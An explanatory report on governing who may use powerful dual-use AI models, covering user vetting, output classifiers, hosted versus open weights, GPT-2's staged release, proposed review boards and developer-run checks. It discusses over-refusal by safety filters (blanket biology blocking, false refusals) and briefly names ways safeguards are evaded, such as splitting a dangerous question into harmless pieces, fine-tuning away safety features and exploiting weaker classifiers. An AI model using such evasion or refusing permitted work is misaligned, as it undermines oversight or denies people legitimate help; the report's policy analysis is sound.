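# Reviewing who may use powerful AI models and for what purposes

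## What it means to review the users and uses of a model

Some AI models can be used both for beneficial work and to cause serious harm. One response is to review the people who want to use such a model, and what they want it for, before they get access or while they have it. A company, a government, or a board set up for the purpose can run the review. The aim is to govern *downstream use*, which is what others do with a model after its developer has made it available.

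*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with an ordinary question that a language model might receive: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher might ask this because antibodies attach to proteins on the outside of a virus, and the researcher needs to know which parts of those proteins a vaccine should present to the immune system. Someone who hopes to make a virus that the immune system will miss might ask the same question, and the same correct answer would help them both. Knowledge like this is *dual-use*, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

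A provider could have the model ask what the answer is for, but anyone can type "I work on vaccines". As Wybitul points out, anything a safety system infers from the conversation depends on what the user chose to write. Someone planning harm can also split an alarming question into harmless-looking questions that a system would answer one by one. Answering everyone leads to some *false approvals*, where the provider lets in someone who will do harm, while answering no one leads to *false refusals* of people who would do none.

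Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this problem when it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and diverted to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut those diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. The company explains why with the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Better filtering helped people whose questions were plainly harmless, but the vaccine researcher's question isn't plainly harmless, so it probably still goes to the weaker model.

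### Reviewing users, filtering outputs, deciding on release

Fable 5's biology block is an output filter. A *classifier*, a smaller AI system, checks requests and answers for restricted subjects and applies the same rule to every member of the public. Deciding whether to release a model is even cruder, because that decision covers every user and every subject. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a developer that cannot treat users differently must either release the model and accept some misuse or withhold it and lose the benefits.

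Reviewing users draws on information from outside the conversation, such as a passport, an employer or a biosafety certificate. *Vetting* means checking an applicant's identity, affiliation, purpose or project before granting access. If different users then receive different forms of access, with conditions attached, this is *managed access*, which some authors call structured access.

Wybitul's proposal combines vetting with filtering. The provider and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and attach a check to each one. In the biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier then monitors the model's output. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up whether the user holds the required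 credential. If so, as with a vaccine researcher who has a biosafety certificate, it lets the answer through. Otherwise, it tells the user which check to complete. Wybitul had not tested this design.

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with the filters on, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the filters lifted in some areas. A more thorough method would be to train a separate model for each class of user, so that the public one lacks the restricted knowledge, but that costs too much to be practical. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a cheaper substitute, a training method called GRAM that isolates chosen capabilities within a single model. One of its experiments separated virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics from general text. The largest model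 in the study had 5 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

### What the provider keeps hold of

Most of these arrangements assume that users can reach the model only through the provider. That depends on who has the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and change the model without the provider.

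Under *hosted access*, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The provider can log what users ask, cap the number of requests, block users who break the rules, and change the rules later. It can also withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. This control is real but imperfect, because people share passwords and screens. Governments can also use it. In June 2026, a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access while some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept theirs.

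An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. The provider cannot see what happens to a downloaded copy, correct it or recall it. Whoever holds the copy can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. People mostly do this to adapt a model to their own work, but fine-tuning can also remove a safety feature or teach the model something its developer deliberately left out. A provider of hosted access can offer fine-tuning too, and Shevlane suggests that the provider could vet each proposed change before making it.

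Some developers have tried a middle way, with little success. Microsoft researchers who built a chatbot called DialoGPT worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the final piece of code that turns its output into text. Shevlane concludes that this left users with either no text at all or, once they found substitute code online, the full chatbot. Another option is to let only approved people download the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls this unreliable because researchers share files, though it does create some barrier. The image generator Stable Diffusion began as a hosted model in 2022, with the weights due to be released later, but they leaked after 12 days. A developer can also attach a *use-restriction licence*, which permits use of the model but forbids listed purposes. This may give the developer a legal claim against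 someone who breaks the terms, but it doesn't let the developer see what users are doing.

### The person, the purpose and the project

Checking the person means confirming their name, their employer, and perhaps a qualification. According to Wybitul, commercial identity checks cost less than two dollars per user. Someone who meets the stated criteria of identity and affiliation is called a *legitimate user*, but meeting those criteria does not establish what they intend.

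A reviewer checks the purpose by reading what the applicant says they will do, such as "vaccine design", and deciding whether it is acceptable. A *legitimate purpose* is a use that the reviewing body considers acceptable, though people disagree about who should set that standard. A project is narrower than a purpose. For example, it might be a specific set of experiments on one virus in one laboratory, with a specified form of access to the model.

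A user, their purpose and their project can each pass or fail review separately. A certified virologist with an admirable purpose may propose an experiment that a careful reviewer would stop, and an amateur with no institutional affiliation may propose a safe one. Reviewing projects also takes more work, because each project needs its own review, while an identity check stays valid for years. Some schemes review all three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for security professionals, requires a government photo ID from individuals, asks every applicant to describe their security work, and separately approves each product or service that an applicant wants to offer to customers.

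Reviewers also know different things at different stages. Before release, they have test results and guesses about future users. When someone applies, they have documents and a statement of intent. During use, they can see the requests themselves, which are the best evidence but come only after the user has the capability. Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for customers of its Mythos models. With an open-weight model, only the review before release is possible.

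### Four questions about any release

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) divides the release decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how. The paper is about access for outside researchers and sets commercial products aside, but the questions apply reasonably well to those too.

A review can cover access to more than the model itself. Liang and colleagues separate direct assets, which let someone use an existing model, from indirect assets (the paper, code, training data and computing power), which help someone build a new one. The most restrictive form of access to direct assets is for the developer to run an outsider's test and send back the results. API access is less restrictive, and possession of the weights is less restrictive still. Each step allows research that the previous one does not. For example, a scientist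 who wants to invent a new fine-tuning method needs the weights, although the developer could let that scientist work on them inside a computing environment it controls.

Liang and colleagues picture the question of *to whom* a developer gives access as a set of rings. Colleagues whom the developer already trusts are in the middle, and the general public is on the outside. Between them are people who answer a public call and are approved. Vetting happens in this ring, and Liang and colleagues would also place a *review board* here, a group that judges individual requests for access, or individual uses, against stated criteria.

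*When* to release a model depends partly on the model itself, such as whether it has passed its safety tests, and partly on outside circumstances. If equally capable models are already public, holding one more back achieves little. The relevant measure is usually called *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The question of *how* concerns what happens after release. Liang and colleagues want developers to maintain a released model as they would software, with a public channel for reporting failures and a notice to users when the model changes.

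### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to answer these questions with GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, so it published the model in four sizes, smallest first. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). This schedule was meant to allow time to study the effects of each version before the next was released.

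OpenAI did not review members of the public before giving them GPT-2. It released a small model to everyone, then a bigger one. It reviewed only four research partners (Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin), with whom it negotiated early access to the larger models under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Shevlane therefore does not count GPT-2 as structured access. Limiting the model's size was a poor control, since the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at dangerous tasks, and nothing stopped users from modifying what they had downloaded.

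Among the partners, Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest, which suggested that the largest model added little risk over the one before it. Middlebury showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model. When OpenAI released the full version on 5 November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse from its monitoring of public forums, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This record doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

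With the next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and approved users one by one. It also reviewed their uses, allowing keyword extraction, forbidding spam, and evaluating the writing of social media posts case by case. Other large companies also became less open. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that language models under six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from big firms, tended not to be.

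Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company would not make its Mythos Preview model generally available, after the model had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Access went to the project's launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted in June that OpenAI, too, was reserving unrestricted cyber capabilities for vetted researchers and for government and corporate partners. GPT-2's partners had received that model to study for a few months before everyone could have it, whereas the organisations vetted in 2026 use theirs for daily work. In November, the public could still use Mythos 5.2 only with filters on, although the underlying model was the same one that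 vetted organisations used.

There are five main positions on what should come next. Some people want an independent board to review each proposal. Others would leave the checking to developers, who already run the computers and see the traffic. A third position, in biology, is that scientific communities should set tiers of access to their own tools. A fourth is that governments should decide who may use the most dangerous models. The fifth rejects review altogether and holds that developers should release models openly and check nobody. The main disagreements are over whether reviewers can recognise a legitimate purpose, whether restrictions last once a user has the model (especially when anyone can download it), and whom the review will wrongly shut out.

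## The case for an independent board that reviews each proposal

Liang and colleagues proposed a *foundation models review board* in the same 2022 article that divided the release decision into four questions. The board would judge requests for access one at a time. (A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-3, that people can adapt to many tasks.) At the time, every developer set its own release policy. Meta and EleutherAI published their models openly, OpenAI offered the public an API, and Google released only papers about its largest models. Liang and colleagues argued that under this arrangement, one developer acting alone could release something unsafe and harm everyone, and companies that didn't share what they learned would each have to discover the same dangers for themselves.

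### How the board would work

Suppose a researcher wants to find out how much of its training text a language model has memorised. A developer has posted a call for proposals that lists the available models and the research the developer considers most urgent. The researcher submits a two- to three-page proposal that explains the goal, the form of access needed and the computing budget. It also includes an ethics statement on what harm the research might do and how the researcher would limit it. If the researcher has sent the same idea to another developer, the proposal links to that application so the reviewers can coordinate.

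The board's chairs give the proposal to at least three reviewers, one of whom is the developer. The reviewers judge its scientific merit, its importance and its ethics statement. They can question the researcher and negotiate, for example by offering API access where the researcher asked for the weights. The chairs sum up the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal. The developer makes the final decision and may ignore the recommendation, but the wider research community could see that it had.

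Board members would come from universities, industry and civil society, and would need to know both what models can do and how technology affects society. Developers would have seats because the board might get little done without them, but they would not control it, because the public would distrust a board that developers dominated.

The plan covered only research, so a hospital that wanted a model for its patients or a security firm that wanted one to test clients' networks could not have applied. Nobody appears to have set up the board. Almost two years later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) still listed it as a proposal, alongside a similar idea from Bucknall and Trager for a special research API with independent reviewers.

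### The argument for judging single cases

The board would decide specific cases, such as whether one laboratory should have six months of API access to test a model's advice on storing vaccines. That is easier than deciding whether people in general should have access to a model that knows a lot about virology. Each decision would concern a particular researcher, purpose, model, form of access and time, which Liang and colleagues think makes the risks and benefits much easier to weigh. If a certified virologist proposes a dangerous experiment, reviewers who have read the whole plan can ask for a safer version instead of refusing outright.

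The board's decisions would gradually establish norms, much as court rulings build up case law. Once the board had approved API access for one memorisation study and refused the weights for another, the next applicant would know roughly what to ask for. Other developers could see what their peers considered reasonable. Nobody would have to write a complete set of rules in advance, which helps when it is unclear what the next model will be able to do.

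The board would also stop any one company from deciding alone. A researcher who hopes to show that a model is biased has to ask for access from the company that the result would embarrass. Outside reviewers could argue for that researcher, and they might give the developer information that changes its decision. Developers would also benefit, since they would get outside help with their models and would no longer be solely responsible for setting the standard. Liang and colleagues call the arrangement democratic, meaning that the community makes decisions through a fair procedure, not that everyone gets access.

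The weak point is that the developer has the final say, so the board's only sanction is publicity. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body with the same limited power, although it would judge developers instead of users. The body would read companies' answers about who can stop a model, and publish which answers withstand scrutiny and why. Publicity can work on a company that cares about its reputation among researchers, but it would probably work less well on one that had already decided to tolerate the criticism.

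### Stanford's review of grant proposals

Since the board never started work, the best evidence about it comes from the two reviews it was modeled on, both of which began in 2020. One is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which considers harm to everyone other than a study's participants, whom universities' institutional review boards (IRBs) already protect. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, releases grant money only after applicants complete this review.

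Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), written by people who run or study the ESR, explains the procedure. Applicants fill in a template, describing what could go wrong, who might suffer and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines then comments on the plan, asks for missing details and points out further risks, and the applicants revise. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it informs the funder. By November 2024, the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million.

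One of those proposals was for an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the template, the researchers realised that someone could also use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel asked for stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the ESR, which began developing a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is fairly close to what Liang and colleagues hoped for, since one hard case led to guidance for later ones.

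The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers involved felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects. These results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects. The researchers also had good reason to be open with the panel. The panel's advice helps someone who has overlooked a risk, but a person who intends harm could use it to write a more convincing application.

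The ESR's records also show that reviewers learn little from knowing that misuse is possible. The panel or the applicants raised the risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of HAI's projects, so a board that refused every proposal with such a risk would turn away most of this research. Reviewers would have to judge how likely and how serious the misuse was, which is much harder than identifying the risk.

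### Ethics review at NeurIPS

The other model was the ethics review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes its second year. The ordinary reviewers, who judge papers on technical grounds, could also flag ethical concerns, and they flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper, so each reviewer had four or five papers. The chairs wanted to educate authors more than police them, and they rejected only one paper from the main programme on ethical grounds. They accepted eight others on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in.

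That year the conference also ran an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags carried some information, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended heavily on which committee read it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the full report on the experiment, attributes the disagreement to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs ran keyword searches and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces and voices.

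The proposed board would avoid part of this problem, because it would read every proposal and wouldn't depend on a busy technical reviewer to flag it. But the ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give, one reviewer found an ethical issue and the other found none in about a quarter of the papers that received two ethics reviews. In roughly another third, neither reviewer found one. These papers were probably harder to judge than most, since someone had already flagged them. But a board would also get hard cases, and with three reviewers per proposal, the outcome would sometimes depend on who the reviewers were.

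Ethics review at NeurIPS is still advisory. Ethics reviewers suggest ways to reduce harm, and authors can choose whether to follow the advice. The main programme committee decides which papers to accept, and it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation (NeurIPS, 2026).

Many authors seem to leave ethical concerns unresolved after a reviewer flags them. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. The study matched by hand 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the ethical concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 (17%) showed a change in the methods or procedures that the reviewer had questioned,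 such as removing names from data or restricting access to it.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper was rejected. The study can't include projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of review. Conference reviewers also see projects late, usually after researchers have collected the data and run the experiments. The ESR and the proposed board would both review projects earlier, while the researcher still needs something from them. Even so, the board's influence would shrink once it had granted access. If the researcher had promised safeguards in return for the weights, somebody would have to check later that they were in place, and the 2022 plan doesn't specify who.

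### Delay and disagreement among medical review boards

IRBs offer more evidence, because hospitals and universities have often had to send one study to many boards. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes a study of traumatic brain injury that needed approval across Europe. Its protocol was observational, meaning that researchers would follow patients without changing their treatment, but some boards decided that it wasn't. Approval took anywhere from one day to nearly a year.

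In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a single study through 14 American review boards. Twelve gave it a quick review and two discussed it at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 required documented consent from participants. Some variation between boards may be reasonable, particularly in Europe, where national rules differ, but these American boards were applying much the same regulations to the same project. Patel and colleagues think unclear definitions and differing interpretations of those regulations may have slowed researchers down.

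Researchers disagree about how much delay the boards themselves cause. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* disputes the claim by Tsan, a critic, that there is "no evidence" that IRB review delays clinical trials. It cites a large multisite study in which the median time from the first planning call to approval was 216 days. That figure includes the time researchers spent preparing their applications, which can be most of the wait. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the local researchers took 45 days to submit the project, and the boards then took an average of 14 days to approve it. Boards were slower in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, which reports a median of 38.5 days to a final decision for two protocols, with a range from 0 to 139.

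A wait of several months would matter more for AI than for most medicine. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months, so a researcher who waited 216 days for approval to study Mythos 5 would have received it after the model was outdated.

Some of these delays can be avoided. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* reports that one committee took a median of 53 days to review large commercial trials because its members were repeating a scientific review that the US drug regulator had already done. After the institution trained the committee's leaders and showed them their own figures, the committee became as fast as the others. A single board that served every AI developer would also spare researchers from applying to several boards, which took up an estimated six to eight months of one national study, according to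 *IRB challenges in multisite studies*. If each company or country set up its own board, AI researchers would soon have the same problem.

### What happens when a company sets up its own board

Companies have tried their own versions of outside review. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices an AI company would face in setting up such a board. The board could oversee model releases and research publications, which would make it something like an IRB with concerns beyond human subjects. It could also advise the directors, review how the company manages risk, or take reports from whistleblowers.

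The board's legal form affects how much power it can have. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company well and can easily get information, but managers can dissolve it whenever they like. An external board is a separate organisation, which makes it more independent, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding. It could also work for several companies at once and gain experience, as the board in the 2022 proposal would have done. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to this, because they would be giving up power. A company that ignores a binding decision has broken its contract and may have to pay damages, but the board can't physically stop a release.

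In 2023, Liang and colleagues knew of only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts the board's members. This makes it harder for Meta to threaten the budget when it dislikes a ruling. The board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million. Liang and colleagues do not say who would pay for the board they propose.

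Who sits on the board matters as much as how it is structured. Schuett and colleagues recommend a mix of technical, ethical and legal expertise. They suggest that a special committee choose the first members and that the board choose their successors. The company should not be able to remove a member for a decision it dislikes. Members also need enough time and information. A board will struggle to judge a complicated release if it meets only a few times a year and sees only what managers choose to show it.

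Google made poor appointments to the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced in 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times a year. Two of them were controversial, and employees petitioned for their removal. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set it up. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, before anyone could judge its advice.

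Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an 11-member board that lasted three years. The board held two official meetings a year and published reports. In 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, it did so without first consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly, and the board effectively ended. Axon later set up an advisory council that comments on a limited number of its products.

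The review board in the 2022 proposal would be better protected against what happened at Google, since no single company would choose its members. It would be less protected against a company that behaved like Axon, because a developer could leave a model out of its calls for proposals and the board would have nothing to review. Making the board's decisions binding would help with the proposals it received, but developers would also need some obligation to send them.

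### Ten thousand applications

Reading every proposal takes a lot of time. As an illustration, suppose that 10,000 people apply in a year, that three reviewers read each application, and that each review takes two hours:

10,000 applications × 3 reviewers × 2 hours = 60,000 hours

If each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, the board would need about 33 full-time reviewers to keep up with this work. The figures are invented, and they leave out the time needed for the chairs' summaries, discussions with applicants and any second review when a project changes.

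Volunteers could do the work instead, but giving each of 10,000 applications three reviews would take 30,000 reviews. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, and at that rate the board would need at least 6,000 people. In 2023, NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers and flagged 502 papers. Its main review handles more than 10,000 papers, but NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 and that finding enough reviewers has become a challenge.

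Ten thousand may be too high an estimate for a board that handles only research, but it is certainly too low for one that handles everybody who might want a powerful model for their job. When OpenAI approved GPT-3's early users one by one, it could at least use its own staff.

The most obvious remedy is triage, in which someone quickly sorts the applications and sends only the difficult ones to full review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the EU's Horizon 2020 research fund did this in stages. Applicants completed a checklist of ethical issues, and in one of the fund's programmes, staff screened out proposals that raised no immediate concerns. At least two outside experts examined the rest, and serious cases received a deeper assessment.

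At a conference on language technology, reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 of them (19%) needed a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Only one of the 56 decisions listed in the report found no issue, so the chairs evidently removed most of the false alarms. If the imaginary board also sent 19% of its 10,000 applications to three reviewers, and spent 15 minutes sorting each application, the total would fall from 60,000 hours to about 14,000, or just under eight years of full-time work. This saving depends on good sorting. The ACL figures don't show how many troubling papers the chairs let through, and the two NeurIPS committees, which did similar sorting, mostly picked different papers.

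Precedent could also save time. After the board had approved 20 similar memorisation studies, one reviewer might be enough for the next. Some of the medical boards in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* accepted another board's earlier decision without reviewing the protocol again. But the case for the board is that it judges each project in its own circumstances, and a decision is less useful as a precedent the more it depends on a particular model and moment. Approval to study one model's knowledge of viruses may be a poor guide for a successor with much more knowledge. Precedents also have to be public to be useful, and the board might not want to publish exactly why it considered a biology project dangerous.

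Stanford HAI advises the US National Science Foundation to add one or two people with the right expertise to its existing grant panels, because this may take less time than setting up a separate process. An AI board could likewise rely on funders to review research that already needs a grant, but it would still have to review all other proposals itself.

Finally, the board could review institutions instead of individuals. If the 10,000 applicants worked at 500 universities and companies, and each institution needed one review of the same length, the work would take 3,000 hours, or less than two years for one person. Each institution would then be responsible for its own staff. The board could learn from genomic data access committees, which decide who may use collections of people's genetic data and already handle requests from researchers at many institutions. But the board would no longer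 read the projects. It would know that a university had a sound biosafety office, but not what the university's virologists were planning. People without an institution would also need some other way to apply.

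## The case for developers checking their own users

A developer that hosts its own model can check whether customers use it as they said they would, because every request passes through the developer's computers. If a customer who asked for access to review its own code starts writing attacks on a power company's software, the developer can notice and close the account the same day. An independent board that reviewed proposals would have to trust applicants to do what they had written, unless the developer shared their requests with it.

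Developers can also process far more applicants. Identity checks cost less than two dollars each, so checking 10,000 people would cost under $20,000, whereas the board would need about 33 full-time reviewers to handle as many. An identity check reveals much less than three people reading a proposal, but a board could hardly read proposals at the scale the companies expect. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Many will want a quick answer, and Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for its basic level of security access within two days.

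The obvious worry is a conflict of interest, since the developer sells access to the model it is supposed to guard. How much this matters depends on what the checks consist of and whether outsiders can tell how well they work.

### Checking the use and checking the user

Shevlane distinguishes controls built into the software from controls on the procedure for using it. Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to diagnose patients with its language model. It could remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model less useful to a nurse revising for an exam. Or it could leave the model unchanged, ask customers what they want it for, and turn away those who want to diagnose patients. Similarly, some laboratories that print DNA to order keep the machine themselves and screen each order before they fill it.

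OpenAI at first relied largely on procedures to control how GPT-3 was used. It sorted uses into allowed, forbidden and case by case, and it reviewed the applications that other developers built on the model. Shevlane reports that OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build such a chatbot by placing a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss a presidential election. OpenAI could read these prompts, so in theory it could notice if the chatbot later began to discuss other subjects.

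Because OpenAI reviewed the application, nobody had to vet the pupils who used it. But reviewing the application instead of its users works only for products with a narrow purpose. A general assistant may help the same person with a tax form, a poem and some network code, and no advance review can determine what it will be used for. A developer that sells one has to learn more about the user, monitor the requests, or both.

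Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might divide an access review into a policy on uses and a policy on users. To write the policy on uses, the developer works out how someone could use a capability to cause harm, weighs that harm against the benefits, and decides which uses to allow. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use, much as university scientists submit protocols for dual-use research. After approval, the developer checks whether the customer's requests match the statement.

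Banks have long watched their customers this way, and Shah and colleagues borrow some of the banks' warning signs, such as a connection from a country under sanctions, a sudden jump in activity, or a change in who owns the account. The first sign is useful only if users can't disguise their location, so the developer may have to forbid VPNs.

US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers spread their money over several days or accounts to avoid being reported, until lawmakers made this a crime. Someone who breaks a dangerous question into harmless pieces is doing much the same. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers penalise attempts to evade monitoring and test customers' fine-tuning data before training a model on it.

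The policy on users is also modelled on what banks do. A developer could ask for government ID, search lists of known terrorists, and look for news reports that connect an applicant with crime. For a riskier organisation, it could find out who really owns it. It could also read the applicant's past requests, for which the closest equivalent at a bank would be old transactions. An honest biologist would build up a long record of ordinary questions through normal use, while an impostor would have to create one deliberately. However, banks make these checks because the law requires them to, whereas Shah and colleagues describe measures that a developer could choose to adopt.

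The developer must also decide what approved users receive. It could keep a separate version of the model for them, or it could give everyone the capable version and check permissions only when a request involves the dangerous capability. Under the second option, a customer who never asks about pathogens would not encounter the check. Shah and colleagues note that this option would let more people use the full model.

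### Wybitul's design in detail

Wybitul proposes a more detailed version of that permission check, which starts by dividing knowledge into categories. Existing rules for biology mostly classify whole organisms, which is too coarse for sorting a language model's answers. Wybitul would have experts divide work with a dangerous pathogen into smaller parts, such as obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and operating the equipment. They would then estimate how often people need each part for harmless and for harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent, because its schedules list the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. The method would fail for any weapon if every part of the work needed to make it were also essential to ordinary science.

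The checks attached to these categories would use existing systems. For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests a commercial identity service or ORCID, a register of researchers. Investigators would have a name to work from after an incident, and knowing this might deter some people. For high risks, the provider would rely on certificates that governments already issue, so it would not need to judge anyone's competence.

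The classifiers that recognise restricted answers need to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and a skilled attacker can exploit that difference. Wybitul instead proposes putting a subject such as virology in its own module inside the model. Answering a virology question would activate the module, and the provider's system would then check the user's permissions. An attacker who kept the module inactive would avoid the check but lose access to the model's virology knowledge. The idea was entirely theoretical when Wybitul proposed it in 2025, but the GRAM training method has since isolated subjects in small models.

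The system would refuse outright only when the classifier was confident that an answer was restricted. In a borderline case, it could write the answer, log the exchange in more detail and put the answer through another safety review before the user saw it. People who repeatedly broke the rules would face tighter limits.

Verification would help honest users whose questions the provider now refuses, because a researcher with the right certificate could get an answer, but it would be a new obstacle for those whose questions it already answers. To estimate how many queries would be affected, Wybitul imagined a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens. Based on Anthropic's data about what people use its models for, this would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Anthropic's own output filters had wrongly refused around 0.5%.

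That 0.85% is an average over all users, including the many who only want help with unrelated tasks such as writing a cover letter. A microbiologist might run into the check several times a day. The figure also covers only one subject, and a provider that added chemistry and cybersecurity would interrupt more people. But users would need to verify themselves only once for each category, so a microbiologist with the right certificate would soon be back at work. One without it would be stuck unless the provider offered the manual approval that Wybitul recommends for people in countries that don't issue such certificates. The estimate covers only the inconvenience to users. Nobody knows how many attackers the checks would stop, because the design is untested.

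### Giving defenders an advantage

In cybersecurity, a developer may have a second reason to check users, which is to get good tools to defenders before attackers have them, a strategy called *differential access*. If a developer refuses a hospital's security team a powerful model, the team will usually go without one. A hostile intelligence service may steal one, build its own, or use a slightly worse open-weight model. Refusing everyone can therefore leave defenders worse off, even though it looks cautious.

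There are three broad approaches, and the choice among them depends mainly on how dangerous the model is:

- **Promote access.** The developer makes a lower-risk tool widely available, and may offer money or early access to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** The developer checks who its customers are and gives them different capabilities, which suits tools of medium risk but takes more administration.
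- **Deny by default.** The developer refuses everyone except a few carefully vetted defenders. In an extreme case nobody outside gets the model at all, and its operator uses it to stage attacks on other organisations' systems and tell them what it found.

A developer would assess the defender as well as the model, asking how much damage an attack on the organisation could do to everyone else and whether the organisation is competent enough to keep a dangerous tool secure. These considerations can conflict. A small water company may be critical to its town but have no staff who could use the model safely. The developer might then do better to equip a security firm that serves many water companies.

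OpenAI and Anthropic now use all three approaches. For example, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* promotes access by offering a specialised biology model for free for work such as disease surveillance and developing medical countermeasures.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its current security program as a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of judging a user's intent with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. The company offered more permissive models to invited security teams, ran automated monitors for suspicious activity, and set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

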